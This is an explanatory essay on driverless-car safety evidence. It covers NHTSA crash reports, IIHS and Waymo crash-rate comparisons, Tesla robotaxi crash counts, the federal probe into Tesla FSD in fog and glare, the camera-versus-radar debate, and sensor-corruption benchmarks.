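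Across software releases, engineers collect cases in which cars made mistakes, work out what the software should have done, retrain or rewrite it, test the result and send it to the fleet. This resembles DAgger, with people again supplying the right answers. The process can catch errors that no car could detect on the road, such as a blind spot shared by all of its sensors, because engineers can compare crash reports, complaints and records from many cars. But an update can prevent only later failures, so its value depends on whether the fix works and how many cars repeat the mistake before it arrives.

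Developers of language models can do much the same by collecting wrong answers and training the next version on corrected ones. A car's advantage over a text-only model must therefore come mainly from the corrections it makes while driving.

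## What crash records show about driverless cars

If a driverless car's corrections on the road prevent much harm, it should crash less often than human-driven cars. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. The US government requires operators of driverless cars to report their crashes but not their miles.

### The federal crash reports

NHTSA has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order applies only to companies that the agency names, which make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. It covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order does not require private owners to report crashes.

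A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window covers cases where the software hands control back to a driver just before the crash. For both kinds of system, the company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. ADS companies have the same deadline when a vehicle needs towing, and must also report less serious crashes once a month.

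An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 narrowed the monthly reports. Until then, an ADS company had to report a crash no matter how slight the damage. Now a minor crash counts only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS vehicle hit something. A robotaxi that scrapes a post still appears in the data, but one that is stopped at a red light when another car taps its bumper usually doesn't. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash. Raw counts from before and after June 2025 therefore measure slightly different things.

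In March 2023, the government approved collecting the reports for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to extend that approval for three more years without changing the order, which it plans to turn into a permanent regulation.

Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of what happened. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether an update fixed a fault or whether the car misread the scene. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supported renewing the order but argued that companies should rarely be able to hide the account of a crash on a public road. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised a similar concern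 about how little the public can learn from redacted records of fatal crashes involving driver assistance.

Some crashes never reach NHTSA because a company has to report only those it learns about. Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks afterward, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports. This gap matters less for robotaxis, whose operators monitor them closely, which is another reason not to compare their raw crash counts with those of driver assistance systems.

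The lack of mileage data is a bigger obstacle. A company with 100 reported crashes may be safer than one with 10 if its cars drove 20 times as far. Several groups asked for changes to the order during the renewal, but NHTSA refused to add mileage. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can demand mileage when it investigates a company. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most other companies.

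### Matching robotaxi reports to human crashes

Comparing Waymo's reported crashes per mile with police statistics would be unfair to Waymo. About half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, including a third of those that cause injuries, while robotaxi companies have reported minor scrapes that few people would report.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, tried to correct for this. Its researchers started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, and published their results in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they deleted hundreds of redundant records, then removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This left 736 crashes.

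The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each of the 736 crashes. They automatically counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, because airbags deploy in harder impacts and are expensive to replace. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they assumed that nobody would have reported the crash. They found that 22% of the crashes met this standard. Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise 50, Zoox 10, and all other companies together 10.

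The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. A person was supervising the car in 25 of its 89 crashes, and the other 64 happened over about 50 million driverless miles. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 85% fewer crashes involving a single vehicle.

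Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles come to about 1.3 per million miles. If that is 68% lower than the human rate, people have about 4 crashes per million miles and would have had some 200 over the same distance. The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, but even if they should have counted twice as many of Waymo's, Waymo would still have had 36% fewer than people. The comparison may even understate Waymo's advantage, since it counts Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report, and many human drivers don't report such crashes.

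The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so the sample there was small. If human drivers would have had five crashes over the same distance, one crash more or less would change the result by 20 percentage points, so a 4% difference would not be meaningful.

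### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's running comparison covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than people would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer in which someone was seriously injured or killed. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The injury figure is close to the 81% that IIHS found using its own filter and a shorter period.

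Waymo counts its own crashes from the NHTSA reports, regardless of fault, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeway driving from both. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it weights the human crash rate toward the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries for underreporting.

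Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. This choice can change a result by a factor of almost two, because the average crash in US police data involves 1.8 vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits another car has the same record as either driver, but comparing its one crash per 100 miles with the human figure of one per 200 makes it look twice as dangerous.

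The table sets the city results from IIHS beside Waymo's later figures for crashes with any injury.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes per mile, compared with people, 2021–2024 | Waymo: its injury crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Waymo: human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 0.86 | 2.49 |
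| Austin | 4% more | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | not studied | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All cities | 68% fewer | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Austin no longer stands out now that Waymo's cars have driven 21 million miles there. San Francisco's result depends heavily on the method used. The city had the smallest crash reduction of the three larger samples in the IIHS study, but it has the largest in Waymo's figures, at 90%. The two analyses cover different years, IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive.

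Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human rate it uses for comparison varies more than threefold. Most of the variation in the percentage reductions therefore comes from the human rate, so a large reduction in one city doesn't mean that Waymo's software drives better there.

Peer reviewers have examined the method in several papers. The most recent one Waymo cites, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in 2025, compared crash rates by crash type over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The current figures use the same method and cover almost five times that distance. Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

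Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance, and that severe crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions, according to Quartz's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Other critics want more independent evaluation because so much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study partly addresses this concern because outsiders decided which crashes counted, but they still relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage figures.

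Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo took part in this study too, but it has less influence over whether a stranger files a claim than over how it describes a crash.

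Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy even in an empty car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell as much as injury crashes did, which suggests that empty seats are not the main reason for the drop in injury crashes.

### How many deaths to expect

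None of these figures covers fatal crashes alone. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

In recent years, about 1.2 people have died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about 3.3 deaths (2.713 × 1.2).

Random variation is large relative to such a small number. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as average US traffic, there would be a 4% chance of no deaths over this distance, a 16% chance of at most one and a 36% chance of at most two. No deaths would therefore be fairly good evidence that the cars are safer than that average. One death would be inconclusive, and two would be almost uninformative. Even three or four deaths wouldn't rule out that the cars are safer than human drivers, because a fleet with half the average risk could have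 that many by chance.

The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes rural highways, large trucks and motorcycles, while Waymo's figures cover city streets, where speeds are lower. If the right rate for those streets were half the national one, human drivers would be expected to have 1.6 deaths over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would still have a one in five chance of having none. The national rate also counts every traffic death, while a robotaxi can be involved in a fatal crash that somebody else causes.

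More driving would make it easier to tell whether Waymo's death rate differs from the national rate. At the national rate, we would expect 12 deaths over a billion miles. If Waymo's cars had that same rate, they would have 6 or fewer deaths less than 5% of the time. Waymo's total rose by roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would reach a billion in three to four years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

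Until then, the count of serious crashes is better evidence. Driverless cars had three where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be chance. This makes a low death rate likely, because most fatal crashes are violent ones like those that cause serious injuries. But it doesn't rule out a rare fatal fault, such as failing to recognise an unusual hazard at full speed, because a fault that appears once in 500 million miles may not have appeared yet.

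### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers without lidar, but comparing them with Waymo's cars may not show how much the extra sensors contribute, because Tesla has changed both its use of safety monitors and its vehicles. It started with a human safety monitor in each car and began removing the monitors in January 2026. In September it added the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi.

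The most recent count is from Motorhead (2026), a financial blogger critical of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* gives a total of 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, based on NHTSA reports. A safety monitor was in the car in 19 of them, and the other 24 were driverless. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight Cybercab crashes, four of them driverless. Most happened at low speed, including one with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour, but one supervised car in Florida crashed at 53 miles per hour.

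Tesla now announces some of its robotaxis' mileage. By the end of September 2026, they had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese article on the company's quarterly results. Dividing the 24 driverless crashes by that distance gives 12 crashes per million miles.

Tesla's 12 crashes per million miles can't be compared directly with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes or the 1.3 police-reportable crashes that IIHS counted, because those two figures exclude most minor crashes and Tesla's doesn't. A fair comparison would apply the same criteria to Tesla's reports. That would probably exclude many of them, since only about one in five crashes in the IIHS study was police-reportable.

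Injury crashes are easier to compare, but Tesla has too few for a reliable comparison. Motorhead mentions one among the driverless crashes. If that is the only one, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles, so the true rate could be far below Waymo's or four times as high. People can also disagree about whether a case counts as an injury crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces an NHTSA report from Dallas in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later alleged that they had sought medical care. The police would probably never hear about a similar event in a private car.

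Both Tesla and its critics have drawn firmer conclusions than the numbers support. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that the company's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" in July 2026. By Motorhead's count, Tesla had reported three driverless crashes a month since May, so the claim depends on what "notable" means.

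Judging by the mileage Tesla announced, its driverless crash rate seems to have fallen, though with so few crashes this could easily be chance. When Tesla cited the 380,000 miles, it had had between six and nine driverless crashes, or 16 to 24 per million miles. The remaining 15 to 18 came over the next 1.6 million miles, or roughly 9 to 11 per million. Motorhead argues instead that crashes rose faster than mileage, because there were nine in August and six in September.

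Five of the 43 crashes also had little to do with the driving software. A remote employee was steering, usually because the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. In two of the five reports, this was clear only from the written account, which companies can ask NHTSA to withhold. Motorhead found no case of remote steering in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Loynds adds that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this doesn't measure how risky takeovers are, because a takeover without a crash produces no crash report.

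Tesla's mileage is therefore enough to calculate a crude crash rate, but not to make a useful comparison with Waymo or human drivers. Even a better comparison would not settle whether lidar prevents crashes, because the companies also differ in their software, maps, training data, years of experience and use of remote staff. They operate under different conditions too. Tesla still kept its Cybercabs off highways in September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026).

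Crash reports also omit traffic violations that don't cause a crash. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles by the agency's estimate, exceed the speed limit in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes related to the complaint. Waymo's recalls also record defects that its crash rate may barely reflect.

### Human drivers have bodies too

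Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, at least on the streets where the cars operate. Contact with the world does not by itself explain the difference, because human drivers also sense their surroundings and act in a closed loop. They see and hear the traffic, feel the car begin to slide, and can be hurt in a crash.

Pezzulo and colleagues stress learning through action, and by that standard a human driver is more embodied than a robotaxi. Human drivers nevertheless have the worse crash record, which counts against the simplest form of the error claim, that more embodiment always means fewer failures. This doesn't show that embodiment is useless, because people and robotaxis differ in many other ways, several of which could explain the result even if better sensing contributed nothing.

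Attention and sobriety are the strongest candidates for explaining why driverless cars crash less. Software doesn't drink, fall asleep or look at a phone. Suppose that people are drunk, drowsy or distracted for 10% of their miles and crash 20 times as often during those miles. Their average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 times the rate of an alert driver. A car that always drove just as well as an alert human would have 66% fewer crashes than the average driver, close to the 68% that IIHS found. These inputs are invented, so the calculation shows only that attention and sobriety could explain most of the difference.

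The types of crash that Waymo avoids are consistent with this. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 2 injury crashes involving a single vehicle, while human drivers would have had about 72. Many of these crashes happen because someone drives too fast or stops paying attention, and preventing them doesn't require exotic sensors. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404. That difference could come from sensors that look in every direction at once, but it could also come from stopping at red lights.

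The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88, and these make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. A car has little control over the driver behind it, however good its sensors are.

A simulation comes closer to separating the effects of caution and sensing. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash, as expected of a car that doesn't speed or run red lights. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This second result is better evidence that its sensing and reactions prevent harm, because it had to detect another driver's mistake and respond in time. But Waymo built both the software and the simulation, and some of the human drivers the software replaced in that role may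 also have been drunk or distracted.

Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, which many people exceed. A car traveling at 30 miles per hour has 44% less kinetic energy than the same car at 40, and it needs less distance to stop. Slower driving could therefore explain part of the reduction in injuries, even if the cars make just as many errors as human drivers.

The maps also help, because a Waymo car approaching a junction already has a record of where the lanes and traffic lights are. Sensors originally collected this information, but it doesn't come from the feedback the car receives while driving. A person can know a road equally well, but the statistics for human drivers also include visitors and people who are lost.

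Waymo's comparison controls for some of its restricted operating conditions, because the human figures come from the same areas and also exclude freeways. But Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages, and crash rates are usually higher late at night. The comparison also contains almost no evidence about snow, one of the conditions in which sensors have the most trouble, because Waymo's cities get hardly any.

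When a Waymo car's software has trouble with a situation, remote staff can give it advice. This advice is a correction from a person, even though the software remains in control. Crash rates don't show how often the advice prevented a mistake.

### What would isolate the sensors

The error claim is about the proportion of errors that feedback catches. Crash rates also don't measure that proportion, because crash records contain only the errors that feedback missed. A car that made 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles and corrected 999 of them in time would crash as often as a car that made one and didn't correct it. During the renewal, NHTSA rejected requiring companies to report near misses, so the federal data will not show the corrected errors.

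A useful test would change only the quality of the sensing. Researchers would take identical cars with the same software, maps, speed limits and remote staff, assign them at random to the same routes, and give half of them a shorter sensor range or one sensor fewer. Removing all the sensors wouldn't give a useful comparison, because a car without any would crash almost immediately. If the crash rate hardly differed between the two groups, Waymo's advantage would have to come mostly from something other than the quality of its sensing.

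That experiment would be slow and unethical on public roads. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each group of cars would have to drive about 37 million miles to have a good chance of detecting a doubled rate. If the rate doubled, the cars with worse sensors would cause about 25 additional injury crashes over that distance.

Comparing the cars with alert, sober people would at least remove the strongest rival explanation, that human drivers are sometimes drunk or distracted. Waymo's simulations use a reference driver that the company describes as unimpaired and looking at the hazard. But nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so no one can calculate alert drivers' crash rate from road data. Even with that rate, the remaining difference would reflect faster reactions, maps and lower speeds as well as the sensors.

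In simulators and on closed tracks, researchers can run controlled tests by removing or corrupting one sensor and keeping the rest of the car the same. They can also deliver intact sensor data half a second late. The car then receives the same information but corrects itself more slowly, so any extra crashes come from the delay. The results of these tests apply to the design tested. Removing lidar from software that was trained with it shows how much that software relies on lidar, but a car designed around cameras from the beginning might do better or worse.

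## When cameras are blinded and the car does not notice

A car can correct its errors only while its sensors still show what is on the road. In glare, fog or dust, a camera keeps producing images at the usual rate, but they show much less of what is ahead. If the software doesn't detect this, it may treat an obscured road as an empty one. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) apparently failed to detect the loss of visibility.

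Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so if the cameras can't see well enough, the software should warn the human driver, who then corrects the car. The investigation therefore concerns both the car's ability to detect when its cameras can't see well enough and its reliance on a human as backup. It covers only the supervised versions of FSD. A robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat would have to slow down or stop by itself.

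### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's driver assistance used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla dropped the radar in May 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, in 2022. Engineers reportedly warned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but he overruled them. Tesla also turned off the radar in older cars that had one, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* points out.

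As Tesla moved to cameras alone, it developed degradation detection software and sent it to new and existing cars. After that, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection software the next day.

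NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged entered an area of glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. About 2.4 million vehicles had the software.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have malfunctioned. The number of crashes under investigation had risen to nine, the number of deaths remained at one, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away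 from having to recall FSD*.

NHTSA had also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024, the allegation was that the system failed to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026, it was that the degradation detection failed to recognise that the system was impaired and warn the driver. In the notice that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA applied this concern to the software "both as originally deployed and later updated".

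### What went wrong in the crashes

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert just before impact is nearly useless. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) toward a stopped vehicle. The driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The car travels 60 m before the brakes act and about 64 m while braking. The alert therefore has to come when the car is at least 124 m from the stopped vehicle, or about four seconds before it would hit it at full speed.

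If fog limits the cameras to 60 m, an alert triggered by the sight of the stopped vehicle will always come too late at that speed. The software has to give the warning when the fog begins, even if nothing is in the way yet, so it has to detect degradation separately from objects.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, the driver might have received the alert half a second earlier and still hit the other vehicle. The public documents don't explain why the update would not have helped in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

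Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Such crashes are harder to find when the software fails to detect poor visibility, because engineers who search their records for crashes that followed a poor-visibility alert will miss those without one. Somebody would have to find them by looking at the video.

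Nine may therefore be an undercount. Since crash records leave out the warnings that worked, the nine crashes show that degradation detection can fail in common conditions, but not how often it fails. They also don't show that FSD does worse in fog than human drivers, who crash in fog too.

### Telling a blinded camera from an empty road

Perception software lists no objects when the road is clear, but it may also list none when dust hides a truck. To tell these situations apart, software needs other evidence from the image, such as low contrast, missing lane markings or a white patch around the sun. But a pale road under a pale sky can look much the same, and the images used to check the cameras come from those same cameras.

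Tesla's method is not public, but NHTSA's questions give an idea of how it works. The agency sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026). Several concern two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asked how many of their training examples showed fog, glare or dust, how often each had been right and wrong, and what cutoff Tesla had set for triggering them.

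The choice of cutoff matters because poor visibility is rare. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive detector that catches 95% of the impaired minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others will produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A stricter cutoff might reduce false alarms to 0.1%, or about 100, but catch only 70% of the impaired minutes. The alerts would be far more believable, but the detector would miss 30 impaired minutes instead of 5.

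These numbers are invented, but NHTSA evidently suspects a trade-off of this kind. It asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether those changes made the software miss more real cases.

### The driver as the correction

A warning is useful even when the driver can see the fog, because the driver doesn't know how much worse the cameras' view has become or how well the software copes with it. Glare can also hit a camera from an angle that doesn't bother the driver. Electrek also describes condensation between a camera's lens and its outer cover, which a driver would notice only by looking at the camera's picture. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

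In 2024, Tesla changed the alert that warns drivers when FSD is degraded from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for a driver who is watching the road, as a supervising driver should. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA asked for the studies and other considerations behind it.

Drivers also form expectations before they get into the car. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implied more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video in which FSD was said to struggle in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The year before, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, questioned statements that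 an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

A driver who believes these statements has less reason to watch the road in fog. Yet the design relies on that driver to act when the degradation detection issues an alert, and to notice the danger unaided when it doesn't. The driver and the detection can therefore fail together, as two sensors can when they share a weakness.

### "Radar Saves Us" and the delayed answers

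In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system.

The document's contents are not public. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly contains" an analysis in which radar detects things that cameras miss, and that it could show Tesla knew of a safety gap. That is plausible given how NHTSA described the document, but Electrek infers it largely from the title. A collection of anecdotes could have the same title, as could a proposal that later tests failed to support.

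Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. On 5 August it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and the next day NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight included requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, details of individual crashes, and the effect of updates on crash rates. Answers about mileage, sensor range in fog, and the detector's error counts were still due in August.

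As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published any of these answers, announced a recall or closed the case. The public may never see most of the answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked material from an earlier response secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use it and others could "smear Tesla's brand" with it. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

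### The case for cameras alone

The most familiar argument for Tesla's design is that people drive by sight, without lidar or radar, on roads with signs and lights suited to human eyes, so cameras and good enough software should be enough too. This does show that vision can support human-level driving when the view is good. In fog, though, people also rely on their ability to tell that they can't see far, and sensible drivers then slow down. FSD apparently lacked that ability in the nine crashes, and without it the comparison with people is much weaker.

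Tesla's second argument is that conflicting sensor readings cause errors. In messages published by Electrek, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that a car with both would be less safe than one with cameras alone. Ordinary car radar has such low resolution that a bridge or a metal sign can register as an obstacle in the lane, so a car that relies on it will sometimes brake when the lane is clear.

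Musk would be right if the software gave a poor sensor too much weight. Suppose a camera estimates the sideways position of the vehicle ahead with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2 m, a radar's typical error is 0.6 m, and the two sensors' errors are independent. If the software averages the two readings equally, the error is 0.32 m, worse than using the camera alone. If it instead weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the camera gets 90% of the weight and the radar 10%, and the error falls to 0.19 m, slightly better than the camera alone. So in clear weather, a poor sensor helps very little even when the software weights it correctly.

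Suppose fog raises the camera's error to 2 m and leaves the radar's unchanged. If the software keeps its clear-weather weights, the combined error is 1.8 m, so the radar barely helps. If the software detects that the camera has got worse and adjusts the weights to match, the error falls to 0.57 m. A car with radar therefore still needs to detect when its camera is impaired, because otherwise it will keep giving the camera too much weight.

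Tesla's third argument is that its "direct photon-counting" capability, which it announced on an earnings call in April 2025, eliminates the degradation from glare. A camera normally processes its raw readings into a picture that looks good to people, which can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. Photon counting presumably means that the driving software works from the raw readings instead. This could reveal a vehicle in front of a low sun, if the light hasn't exceeded the maximum that the sensor can record.

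Photon counting helps less with fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA asked for the test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the capability. It also asked whether photon counting would have improved detection in each of the crashes. Those answers would show whether glare is still a problem and, if so, in which cars.

### The case for mixed sensors

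Radar is useful in fog because its waves are much longer than fog droplets are wide. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while a fog droplet is around a hundredth of a millimetre across, so the waves pass through with little scattering. Visible light has a wavelength much shorter than the droplet's width, and the droplets scatter it strongly. Fog also scatters lidar's infrared light, so adding lidar would help less in fog than adding radar. Lidar can work in the dark, though, because it supplies its own light.

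A second kind of sensor can also reveal that the first has failed. If radar detects a large object 80 m ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the software can slow down and alert the driver without knowing which sensor is wrong. If a car has only cameras and fog affects them all in the same way, the software gets no such warning. This is probably the strongest argument for mixed sensors in the crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, because vehicles reflect radar well.

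Even so, false radar detections produce the same kind of contradiction on a clear day, so Musk's objection still applies. Designers can limit the damage by making the car respond gently when the sensors disagree, for example by easing off the accelerator instead of braking hard. The old radar also might not have prevented the one death, because the victim was a pedestrian and people reflect radar much more weakly than vehicles do.

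Musk has accepted part of the case for radar. In the same exchange with Electrek, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, named high-definition radars that did exist and got no reply on that point. Lambert adds that such radars are now widely available. If so, the two sides disagree mostly about whether the radar Tesla removed was good enough to keep, and whether today's is good enough to add.

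### What the filings can settle

NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the software recognising it and the driver getting an alert. With complete answers, engineers could repeat the braking calculation above using real numbers and work out the speeds at which the degradation detection warns the driver too late.

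The filings could also show whether Tesla's updates worked, because NHTSA asked for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each one. Even an excellent updated detector might not reduce crashes by much if drivers respond slowly to its alerts.

They are much less likely to settle the dispute about radar. No public filing gives a crash rate for the same car with radar, and NHTSA's request for mileage probably won't produce one. The agency asked Tesla for monthly mileage from July 2024 onward, about three years after the switch to cameras began. That data will make it possible to calculate crash rates for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, but all of the FSD mileage will come from cars that drive by camera alone.

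Crash rates for the older cars whose radar Tesla turned off can't isolate the effect of losing radar, even though the same vehicles drove both with and without it. Tesla has since rewritten the driving software and made FSD available to many more people, and either change could also have affected the crash rate. The most relevant records to request are Tesla's tests in poor visibility before and after the 2021 switch, with comparisons between versions. Such tests could show how many vehicles the radar detected that the cameras missed, though estimating crashes from that number would require assumptions about how the car and driver would have responded.

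## Experiments with bad weather, faulty sensors and deliberate deception

Researchers can use a computer to compare what the same car would detect on the same road in clear air and in poor visibility, a comparison that NHTSA's files on the Tesla visibility crashes don't allow. They start with sensor recordings of real drives in which people have marked the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. They alter the data, for instance by adding fog to the camera images, and run the same perception software on both versions. Because the street and the traffic are identical, any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration.

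Such tests cover detection but not the rest of driving. The recording stays the same whatever the software detects, so the software cannot brake the car or move it to get a second look.

### How a corruption benchmark works

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, wrote software for 27 types of corruption, each with five levels of severity. The types range from rain and camera noise to fast-moving objects and misaligned sensors. The team applied them to three public collections of recorded driving (KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo) and tested 24 detectors. Researchers still use the corrupted collections as a standard test. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports scores on the KITTI and nuScenes versions.

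A detector is the part of the perception software that lists objects, with a category, position and confidence for each. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the centre of a real object of the same category.

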